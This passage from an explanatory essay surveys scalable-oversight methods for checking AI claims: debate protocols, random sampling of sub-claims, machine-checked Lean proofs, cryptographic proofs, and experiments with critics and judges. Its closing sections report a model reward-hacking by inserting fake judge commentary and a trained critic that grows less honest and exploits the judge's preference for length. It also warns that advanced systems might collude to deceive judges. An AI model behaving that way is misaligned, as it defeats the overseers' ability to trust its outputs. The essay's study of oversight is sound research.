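chance of picking a misreported one. It doesn't need to know which papers are misreported, or even to understand them.

If a paper is too long for the judge to assess directly, the AI has to break that sub-claim down as well. Suppose the argument has three levels, with 99 sub-claims under each claim and the same two-thirds majority every time. The opponent draws one sub-claim at each level, and the judge decides the last one. If the original claim is false, the chance of following the falsehood all the way down is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. One run will probably miss it, but after 191 runs the chance of having caught the AI at least once is at least 95 percent, since (63/64)¹⁹¹ is just under 0.05. Checking the full tree would mean checking all 99³ = 970,299 sub-claims at the bottom level.

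The opponent has to understand how the argument fits together. All parties agree in advance on a rule for combining the sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and the judge must be able to see that the sub-claims settle the claim above them. The opponent uses the rule and the AI's stated answers to work out how likely it should be to draw each sub-claim. It gives each sub-claim a weight, keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible while ensuring that every set of sub-claims that could overturn the conclusion if false has a total weight of at least 1. For a majority vote, anyone can do this by hand. If the AI claims 66 supporters out of 99, at least 17 must be false to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17. For an irregular rule with many sub-claims, the calculation could be much harder.

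In a simple case, then, the opponent could be a short program with a source of random numbers. The numbers must be unpredictable, because an agency that knew which sub-claims would be drawn could put its false ones among the rest. The opponent doesn't need access to the agency's AI, although it does in prover-estimator debate. The same method of drawing sub-claims works against every strategy the agency could use, and it works for each individual claim instead of on average.

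Most of the extra work from repetition falls on the agency's AI and the judge, not the opponent. In each run, the agency's AI has to answer 99 sub-claims on each of three levels. That comes to up to 56,727 answers over 191 runs, and an honest AI has to get them all right. The opponent makes 573 draws. The judge decides 191 questions, which would take almost 32 hours at ten minutes each. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same dispute with a single question to the judge, but only if the opponent could go through all 970,299 sub-claims. A city with a weak opponent can compensate by having its councillors spend more time judging, provided the argument is stable.

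The judge would also have to be extremely accurate. The theorem treats the judge's answers as correct by definition, so an honest AI never loses a run. If the judge instead wrongly rejected one true sub-claim in 100, an honest AI would have an 85 percent chance of losing at least once in 191 runs. The city therefore couldn't treat a single loss as proof of a false claim. It would have to compare loss rates, which would be 1 percent for an honest AI and might be only about 2.5 percent for a dishonest one. Telling those rates apart reliably would take many more than 191 runs.

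### True claims that these rules reject

Li and colleagues also consider an AI that reports 50 supporting papers out of 99. Misreporting one paper is enough to change the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Their protocol lets the opponent object that the argument is too sensitive, and the AI then loses even if all 50 papers support the claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the limit precisely. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ × ε. The value of ρ is 4 for the two-thirds majority, 50 for 50 papers out of 99, and n for an argument that needs all n of its sub-claims to be true. Sampling catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so over d levels the number of runs has to grow in proportion to ρᵈ.

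How much the opponent has to check therefore depends heavily on how the city agency words its claim. If the agency claims that all 10,000 decisions were correct, ρ is 10,000, and the opponent would have to check almost all of them. Suppose instead that it claims only to have met a standard of nine in ten, and reports 9,700 correct decisions. If it actually missed the standard, at least 701 of those 9,700 must be wrong. A decision drawn at random from them then has at least a 7.2 percent chance of being wrong, and 40 draws are enough for a 95 percent chance of finding an error. But if the agency reports exactly 9,000 correct decisions, ρ rises to 9,000. An agency that comfortably beat its target can therefore prove it with few checks, while one that only just met the target can't, even though both are telling the truth.

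Mathematical proofs are also excluded, since a single bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the claims people care about are either exact ones, which a computer could verify through a formal proof, or ones that rest on a mass of uncertain evidence, which tend to be stable. Benefits law mixes the two. A claimant may be entitled to a payment only if every condition holds, and some of the conditions call for human judgment. A judge can check a dozen conditions one by one, but long arguments that depend on every step and rely on judgment throughout remain a problem.

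In both protocols, the stability requirement reduces completeness but not soundness. An agency can't get a false claim accepted by making its argument more delicate, because delicate arguments lose. This trade-off suits citizens who want protection from false official claims, but it hurts a claimant whose own true case rests on a delicate argument, since that case would lose too.

### A limit that a cleverer opponent can't remove

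Li and colleagues prove that a more ingenious opponent can't avoid this repetition, as long as human judgment is available only as answers to questions. The result holds even though their setup makes the checker's task easier than in a real debate. The opponent is honest and shares everything with the judge, and both see the complete tree of sub-claims before they start.

The proof compares a world where everything the agency's AI claims is true with one where a few answers at the bottom of the tree are different and change the conclusion. The two worlds look identical until the opponent or the judge asks about one of those answers. If the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, the differences can always be placed where a given checker seldom looks. After m questions about human judgment, the checker's probability of accepting the claim can differ between the two worlds by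 at most m/ρᵈ.

In the three-level example, with ρ equal to 4, a checker that always accepts the true claim and rejects the false one 95 percent of the time needs at least 61 questions, because 0.95 × 64 = 60.8. The sampling protocol uses 191, so a better method might cut the number of questions by about two thirds, but no more.

The limit covers the opponent's questions as well as the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge may need only one answer from a person, but the opponent has already predicted human answers throughout the tree, and each prediction counts as a question. Extra reasoning power doesn't reduce the number of questions, because in this model the only way to learn what people would say about a sub-claim is to ask about it.

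Real opponents may not be so restricted. An experienced auditor often knows where to look, and an AI that can solve the same problems as the agency's AI may have a good idea of where it tends to go wrong. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could make use of such knowledge. If one could, a strong opponent would be worth more than the current theory allows. As the theory stands, the strength an opponent needs depends heavily on the protocol and on the kind of claim:

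| Protocol | What the honest opponent needs | Claims covered | What fails if the opponent falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Enough computing power to know which part of any argument is false | Everything in PSPACE | The opponent guesses where the flaw is, and false claims pass |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Time to go through the whole argument, and accurate predictions of human judgment | Claims whose full argument is short enough to write out | The opponent overlooks the bad step, and the false claim passes |
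| Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) | Somewhat more computing power than the prover, and the ability to query it freely | Claims with a stable argument that branches little and whose sub-claims the prover can answer | The prover exploits errors in the estimates and can profit from false claims |
| Random sampling of sub-claims (2026) | An understanding of how the argument fits together, unpredictable draws and enough repetitions | Claims with a stable argument whose sub-claims the prover can answer | Too few draws, or predictable ones, miss the false sub-claims |

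## Claims that can be checked without an opponent

A short program could serve as the opponent if its only task is to draw sub-claims at random. Some claims can be checked without any opponent, because the side making the claim can hand over evidence that anyone can test.

### Certificates and machine-checked proofs

The simplest evidence of this kind is a certificate, which may be very hard to find but is easy to test. Suppose the city agency has to schedule 10,000 appeal hearings around rooms, interpreters and legal deadlines. If it claims to have a schedule that meets every deadline, it can publish that schedule, and a councillor can test it on a laptop in seconds. The councillor doesn't have to trust the AI that found the schedule, or need an opposing AI to check it.

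If the agency claims that no such schedule exists, it needs to publish a proof, which could be far too long for a councillor to follow. The length matters less if a program can check the proof.

A result from October 2026 shows how far this can go. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives you n on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. You have to find out whether any of the 2ⁿ possible settings satisfies every rule. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. The exponent in OpenAI's method grows like n × log log n / √(log n), which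 is a shrinking fraction of n as n grows, so no such c exists.

Nobody could confirm this by running the method. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the announced speed tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Checking the paper by reading it was also hard. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) relays a report in *Science* that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

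But both companies also released proofs in Lean, a language in which the author spells out every step. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before. This check doesn't require any understanding of the subject, and it works the same way whether an honest or a dishonest AI wrote the proof. Length is hardly an obstacle either, because nobody has to read the whole proof. The first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, and the Lean proof that its model Claude wrote in 11 days has 13 million lines.

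The software around the kernel can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean to accept a nonsense proof of the same theorem. Two parts of Lean gave different results when a program cut one character out of a text at an extremely distant position. One returned nothing and the other returned the whole text, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. Anyone who had used Lean to list the proof's assumptions would have seen one that didn't belong.

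### What a checked proof leaves open

A bigger gap can exist between the theorem Lean checked and the theorem somebody announced. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but a reader still has to decide whether that statement means what the paper claims. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper does. Szeider read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for the slower time, which is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Novaknown reports that Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper, and kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could read it. Both companies' Lean proofs also counted steps on a different theoretical computer from the one in their papers. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, later reported checks that closed this gap.

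Even when the statement is right, the check doesn't cover the argument that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and they asked ChatGPT to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a valid Lean proof built on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which left the error in the written argument. They also found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. For example, one written estimate uses four extra derivatives and the Lean version uses five. A benefits office could have the same mismatch if its letter gave one reason for stopping a payment and the checked proof relied on another,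 and the claimant would then spend the appeal arguing against the wrong reason.

Suppose the agency proves in Lean that all 10,000 of its decisions follow the benefit rules. Someone had to translate those rules from the law into the file. If the translation counts every payment from an employer as monthly income, the proof can be correct and the 50 people with back payments will still lose their benefits. The council could reduce this risk by writing the formal rules itself before the agency submits anything. Lean users do something similar with a challenge file, which fixes the statement to be proved in advance. Rute (2025) recommended such files in a discussion among Lean users, but added that the statement itself can be formalised incorrectly.

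Writing rules formally also takes work. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses a step in a well-known proof that he had considered too obvious to mention, but that was very complicated to put into Lean. AI now does much of this work, and OpenAI released a Lean proof of a harder result in the same area before Fortnow published the post. But AI can't remove the difficulty with "good cause", because the law leaves the phrase open on purpose and a formal definition would change the law.

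### Proof that a program ran

A rented server can prove that it ran a program correctly without a second server checking the result. It attaches a short cryptographic proof that the stated program produced the stated output from a stated input. Checking the proof takes far less time than running the program again. Blockchains already use such proofs, which cryptographers call SNARGs (succinct non-interactive arguments). Some kinds also keep the input hidden, so an agency could in principle prove that it ran its published program without revealing anyone's file.

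SNARGs are secure only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) doubt that the supervision of AI should depend on beliefs of this kind, because AI has begun to overturn them. They cite the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a subexponential algorithm, built on that refutation, for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

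Neither a rerun nor a SNARG would catch the back-payment error, because the error is in the program itself. Off-the-shelf SNARGs and the older proofs they were developed from also can't handle a computation that pauses for a person's input.

### Why human judgment called for a second debater

In theory, a single untrusted party can prove as much as a debate can. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a weak checker who can draw random numbers and question one all-powerful prover can settle every question in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues showed that debate covers the same class of questions, which raises the question of what the second debater adds.

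The answer lies in how these proofs work. Take two switches, x and y, where 1 means on and 0 means off, and a single rule that at least one of them must be on. The expression

x + y − xy

equals 1 for a setting that satisfies the rule and 0 for one that doesn't. Adding it up over all four settings therefore counts the settings that satisfy the rule, and the count is 3. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that it is 4.

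The checker asks the prover to sum over y only and leave x as a variable. The correct result is x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3, which would expose the prover. The prover therefore sends a false formula whose values at those points add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. The checker then picks a random number for x, say 7, for which the prover's formula gives a sum of 15. The checker calculates x + y − xy itself at x = 7, gets 7 when y is 0 and 1 when y is 1, and rejects the claim because these add up to 8, not 15.

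Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula from the prover goes undetected only if the checker picks the one number where it gives the right value. With 100 switches, the checker repeats this for each switch in turn, which takes about 100 rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ additions. The lines become curves, which can cross more often, but a number picked at random from a large enough range will still almost certainly not be one where they cross.

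All this depends on the expression having a value when a switch is set to 7, a position no real switch has. Human judgment has no value for an impossible input like that. A panel can decide whether a claimant had good cause to leave a job, whether or not her employer had cut her hours, but it can't say what it would decide if the answer to "Did the employer cut her hours?" were 7.

A proof method *relativizes* if it still works when the computation can consult any box that nobody can look into, such as the human-judgment oracle. The proof of IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and for some boxes no other proof could take its place. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that Bouland and colleagues constructed a box for which a single prover can't convince a weak checker of everything that a quantum computer with the same box could efficiently compute.

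Debate does relativize, because the two sides narrow their dispute to a single answer from the box, which the judge can check by querying the box. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) write in *How to Avoid Debate* that this property is why researchers added a second debater. They quote the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

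### What a single prover can still do

Chen and colleagues think that relying on a second debater assumes too much. Debate needs two AI systems that are properly motivated to argue against each other and have the same computational abilities, and at least one of them must be truthful. They worry most about truthfulness, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in a given case.

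Some claims still need an opponent. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover proof can work efficiently for all computations that consult an oracle. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a computation that queries the oracle many times and whose result changes if any one answer is wrong. Similarly, the agency's claim that all 10,000 decisions were correct is false if any one decision was wrong. If exactly one was, a checker who puts 1,000 files to a panel has a 90% chance of missing it. The agency's AI can't make up for this by saying more about the other 9,000 files, because a dishonest AI can say anything an honest one would. An opponent that knows which file is wrong can name it, and the panel then has to read only that file.

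Chen and colleagues found two settings where the theorem doesn't apply. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. (This is close to the stability that some debate protocols require.) The agency's AI first lists every human judgment it relied on and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't alter the list later. It then proves, by methods much like those behind SNARGs, that these judgments lead to the result it claims. Finally, the checker draws entries at random and asks people whether those entries are right. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the entries must be wrong, so a number of draws proportional to 1/ε will probably find a wrong one, however long the list is.

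Other versions work even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The simpler one requires that no question to a person depend on an earlier answer. Benefit decisions often break that condition. For example, the agency asks whether a claimant had good cause for resigning only if she did resign. The more general version allows such chains of questions, but the number of judgments it needs grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

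They argue that robustness is natural to expect because people make mistakes, and a result that one mistake could overturn wouldn't mean much. A developer could also build in robustness by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This works better for statistics about many cases than for a single case. Suppose a claimant must meet 12 conditions and three people judge each one. She can lose the benefit if two of the 36 answers are changed, both on the same condition. A checker sampling answers at random would have to go over 28 of them to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of those two, which saves very little work compared with checking all 36.

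The second setting needs no robustness and only one question to the oracle, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial, a formula like x + y − xy. Two different formulas of this kind agree at so few points that checking one random point almost always exposes a false one. A database can be converted into such a formula, so a tax office that citizens trust could convert its income register. Computing the formula's value at the checker's random point would require the whole register, but only ordinary arithmetic. But a panel's opinions about good cause can't be meaningfully extended to the in-between points.

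The follow-up by Guan and colleagues removes the cryptography. Whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. The checker asks about one entry in the list, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The AI can't fit its second answer to its first, because it has no memory of the first. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the largest computation consulted its oracle about 67 million times, and the checker typically needed only about 76 answers. The oracle was a small image classifier, like the judge in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, and the test computations were all robust, so the result shows that the protocol runs but is little evidence about human panels. The checker also has to control the machine the AI runs on, and the guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes anywhere that the checker can't rewind. A developer can meet these conditions during training,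 but a council that reaches the agency's AI through a provider's website can't.

### A spot check on the benefit agency

The last step of Chen and colleagues' robust protocol is a spot check, and a city can use that part without any of the cryptography. Suppose the agency claims that no more than 5 percent of its 10,000 decisions were wrong, and a councillor reads 59 files drawn at random. If more than 5 percent were in fact wrong, the chance that all 59 files are right is less than

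0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048,

so the councillor has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. At ten minutes a file, this takes about ten hours. It would take no longer if the agency had decided ten million cases.

The councillor must be able to judge a file. If she recognises only half of the errors, an error rate of 5 percent looks like 2.5 percent, and her chance of finding an error falls from 95 percent to about 78 percent. She would need to check 119 files to bring it back to 95 percent.

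She must also draw the sample herself, after the agency has fixed its records. The agency must not be able to predict her choice, as in the debate protocol that draws sub-claims at random. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves a related result about proofs that anyone can check without questioning the prover. A checker that follows a fixed procedure and looks at only a small share of the answers can accept a false claim about a majority, even though majorities are robust. The agency should therefore publish fingerprints of all 10,000 files before the councillor chooses by lottery, perhaps in public.

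Finding an error does not prove the agency wrong. Even if only 1 percent of its decisions are mistaken, a sample of 59 files will contain at least one mistake about 45 percent of the time. A council that treated any error as a refutation would reject a good agency that often, which is a failure of completeness. It can avoid this by reading 181 files and tolerating up to four errors. An agency with more than 5 percent of its decisions wrong would then fail at least 95 percent of the time, and one with 1 percent wrong would pass about 96 percent of the time. This takes about 30 hours of reading instead of ten.

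The method works poorly when errors are rare. The councillor would have to read about 600 files to have a 95 percent chance of drawing one of the 50 with the back-payment error. If only one file were wrong, she would have to read 9,500 for the same chance. An AI could screen all the files instead, but it would also flag some sound decisions.

### Which claims need an opponent

The agency's claims can be sorted by the evidence that would settle them:

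| The agency's claim | What can settle it without an opponent | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The published totals match the files | A program that adds up the files | Whether the files are right |
| Everyone whose payments stopped got a letter first | A program that compares two sets of dates | Whether the letters made sense to the people who got them |
| The published program made the decisions | A cryptographic proof or a rerun | Whether the program follows the law |
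| At most 5 percent of decisions were wrong | A random sample drawn by the checker | Which of the other decisions were wrong |
| Every decision was right | Nothing short of reading almost every file | |
| The system is fair | Only the figures for comparisons that somebody has already chosen | Whether they are the right comparisons |
| There was no better way to do it | Usually nothing | |
| Nobody is missing from the records | Nothing in the agency's own files | |

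The first four claims are about sums, counts and rules, and a council that has the records can test them with very modest tools.

Fairness is harder to check than a count. Anyone with the data can compare error rates between groups, but someone has to choose the groups. The agency might truthfully report equal error rates for men and women while its system is wrong twice as often about people with irregular shifts, a group nobody thought to compare. Once an opponent suggests that comparison, a simple program can run it. People may still disagree about which differences are unfair, and no calculation can settle that.

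Omitted options follow the same pattern. If the agency claims that stopping payments was the cheapest way to recover money, one cheaper plan refutes it. A councillor may be able to check that plan's costs in an afternoon, and doesn't have to trust whoever proposed it. The agency has little reason to look for such a plan, but an opponent does. Thinking of the plan may take a very capable AI.

Missing records are even harder to catch, because a lottery can only draw from files that exist. Suppose a woman's online application crashed before the system saved it, and the agency never opened a file for her. The councillor could read all 10,000 files without learning that she had applied. Even an AI far stronger than the agency's would do no better with the same files. Somebody has to find her through a list that the agency doesn't keep, such as a helpline's call log or the claimants' association's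 own records.

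## How good a critic has to be in experiments

An opponent's suggestion, such as a comparison nobody thought of or a cheaper plan, is useful only if the judges can tell whether it is any good. The theorems mostly assume that they can. Experimenters test this assumption by having AI systems argue about questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge doesn't, and counting how often the judge ends up right. They usually compare debate with consultancy, which has no opponent. Some newer experiments use a critic, an opponent that says whether it agrees with another model's answer and why, without having to defend an answer of its own.

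### Stories that the judge could not read

Up to 2024, debate did best when the debaters could see something that the judge couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the questions were about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story, argued for different answers over three rounds, and quoted from the text. A program marked every quotation that appeared in the story, and the judge was told to trust only those. After a debate, human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent with a consultant and 60 percent with no help. For AI judges the figures were 76, 54 and 48 percent.

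If a councillor may not open claimants' files but gets certified extracts from both sides, the opposing AI helps by producing the payslip that the agency left out, which requires access to the file more than cleverness.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues had already found that debate helped when the text was hidden from the judge. The gain weakens when the judge can see the text, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* takes as a sign that some of it came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic problems in which nothing was hidden. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank, and debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone. At that point there was good evidence that an opponent helps a judge who lacks the records, but little evidence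 that it helps a judge who has the records and can't understand them.

### When the honest side argues less well

The scores for the science-fiction stories come from debates between copies of one model, so neither side was the better debater. To test the effect of skill, the experimenters also held a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models. They made some debaters more persuasive by having the model write several drafts of each argument and keep the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. They then rated all the debaters on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. A player with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of games, and one with a 400-point lead about 91 percent.

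Each debater got one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, so the truth gave them a head start. In this model, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((W − R)/400)),

where R is the honest debater's rating for right answers and W is the opponent's rating for wrong ones. A less persuasive honest side is still the favourite if the head start is bigger than the gap in skill. Suppose the truth is worth 100 points. An honest debater who is 50 points less persuasive than the opponent should then win about 57 percent of debates, and one who is 200 points less persuasive should win about 36 percent.

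The tournament is weaker evidence about lopsided debates than the formula might suggest. It used the Swiss system, which pairs competitors with similar records, and each debater played only four matches. The head start also grew with skill, so it was smallest for the least persuasive debaters, who would need it most. Still, even an outmatched opponent may be better than none, because in consultancy, where there is no opponent, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

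In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a different gap, between the judge and the debaters. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On most of their question sets, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading judges. From these trends they estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7 percent of the time when the stronger system is 400 points ahead. Their estimates for three other oversight games, such as spotting a backdoor in computer code, are between 9 and 14 percent.

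That comparison makes debate look better than it should, because a judge who tosses a coin is right in half of all debates, whereas a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. The estimate is also a projection, since the models' ratings in the experiments span only 274 points. And it assumes that the weaker system can use a chain of intermediate models, each checking a slightly stronger one, whenever that improves the odds.

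Engels and colleagues assume that both debaters argue in good faith, and they warn that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. One model played both debaters, so only the judge fell behind, and the projected benefit was almost gone when the gap reached 400 points. An opponent as strong as the agency's AI may therefore still be of little use to councillors who are too far behind both.

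### The critic has to be better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* provides the most direct evidence on how good a critic must be. It covers 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model writes a solution and argues for it. A critic reads the solution, agrees or disagrees, and gives its reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The judge sees everything except the official answer, and neither the first model nor the critic has to argue for something it thinks is false.

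The experimenters scored judges in a way that gives no credit for agreeing with everything. For the solutions that the judge calls wrong, they take the share that really are wrong (precision, P) and the share of all wrong solutions that the judge caught (recall, R), and combine them as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They do the same for the solutions the judge calls right, and average the two results to get a score out of 100. The table gives the gain in this score when a critic joins.

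| Model that solved and criticised | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points, or 7.3 with simpler instructions to the judge |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | None detected |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | None detected |

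The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The experimenters measured this by having the judge assess the solutions without seeing any arguments, then comparing its score with the critic's. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic and judge scored about the same. Every model in the experiment was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone wasn't enough to make a critic helpful. The models solved between 60 and 74 percent of the problems on their own, and judged between 76 and 91 percent of solutions correctly.

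The judge also had to check what the critic told it. The experimenters reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67 to 82 percent of them without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, where it mostly summarised who had claimed what. A councillor does the same by noting that "the association disputes this figure" without looking at the payslip. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91 percent of the reviewed verdicts that followed a debate.

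In those pairings the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. A critic therefore helps only if it beats the judge, and the better it is, the more it helps. If the association's AI misses a third of the agency's mistakes, councillors who rely on it will probably miss many of the same ones.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. Judges in the successful pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than under consultancy, and rejected about as many right ones. In theorists' terms, soundness improved and completeness barely changed. But the experiment covered only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in every one, so it can't separate their effects. The tests could also have missed a gain of less than three to five points in the unsuccessful pairings.

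A better judge can partly replace the critic. When the experimenters replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written the solutions, debate's advantage over a consultant fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge did as well with debate as before, but now did nearly as well with a consultant. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference with the larger pair of Qwen models and made the judge worse with the smaller pair. An agency that brings in another expert to argue separately for the agency's answer therefore probably gives councillors little check on it.

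### One objection or a full exchange

A single critique did as well as a full debate. When the experimenters removed all later speeches, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This seems to conflict with the original argument for debate, that each side needs a chance to answer because an objection can be misleading.

The difference probably lies in what the critics' instructions and training rewarded. These critics were free to agree, and when they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions. They seldom invented flaws in right ones, so a reply had little to correct. An association trying to win back payments for its members has a reason to object even when the agency is right. The agency would then need to reply, and the experiment is no evidence that councillors could do without that reply.

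### The weaker critic that the experiment left out

In all five pairings, the critic was the same model as the one it criticised. The results therefore show that a critic of equal reasoning ability can help a weaker judge, but the two failures show that equal ability isn't enough to make a critic useful. The experiments didn't test whether a weaker critic works, even though the condition allows for one.

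To test this, researchers could have the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model criticise the 122-billion-parameter model's solutions in front of the 4-billion-parameter judge. The criticism might help, since the critic only has to outdo the judge. But *Variation in Verification* found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. A critic that beats the councillors when the agency runs a modest model could therefore lose its advantage when the agency upgrades.

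A city could test for this before relying on a critic. It could take 200 past decisions that a tribunal has reviewed, hide the rulings, and ask the councillors and the critic separately which decisions were wrong. If the councillors sort 140 correctly and the critic sorts 170, the critic could help them. If both sort 140, it probably couldn't. The city should also check whether councillors open the files when the critic objects, and repeat the test whenever the agency changes its AI. But the test would cover only the kinds of cases that people appeal, and a claimant who never understood why her payments stopped may not have appealed.

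### People as judges

The judges in the code and logic experiment were all AI models, but councillors are people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment with 507 people, divided among five procedures. The questions concerned ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after reading a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

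Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, or from 38 to 53 of 92 people, so the main result rests on a net gain of 15 people, fewer than a fifth of the participants. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could be chance, but people became more confident. An agency chatbot that answers councillors' questions could also make them more confident without making them more accurate.

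The comparison between the two groups is less secure than the gain within the debate group. People in the debate group started with accuracy below chance, which left them more room to improve. They finished about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but with only 80 or 90 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Hearing an honest debater as capable as the dishonest one helped the debate group, but more than four in ten were still wrong afterward.

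How a council combines its members' opinions may also matter. The experimenters combined people's separate verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to the votes of more confident people. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with one another, going from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. More confident people were generally right more often. Of everyone who had read a debate on the statement in question, 61 percent were right, compared with 74 percent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A council could therefore have its members vote before they confer, and ask for more evidence when few of them feel sure.

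AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model whose parameters are public, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The experimenters suggest that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be talked out of a right answer. If so, a council that replaced its members with a cheap AI judge might lose the benefit of having an opponent.

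### Critics that learn to win

The experiments described so far did not train the models, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to do so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model answers questions, an AI judge scores the answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that scored well. If the judge has a weakness, the model learns to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

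Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to add fake commentary from the judge to its solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such commentary. The judge's scores kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined.

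They then had the same model also play a critic, which was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solution lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding a critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. The two-point gain in peak accuracy is modest, and Kenton and colleagues care more that it lasted. Without the true answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

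This worked only when the critic kept learning. In preliminary runs where the critic stayed fixed while the solver trained, the results were about the same as with no critic, or worse. Of all the experiments, these runs come closest to testing an opponent that falls behind. The evidence is thin, since Kenton and colleagues describe the runs in a single sentence, but it fits the worry about upgrades. An association that buys an AI once and keeps it for five years may end up with one too weak to be an effective opponent.

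Training also made critics less honest. Early on, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. A council could cap the length of objections too, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

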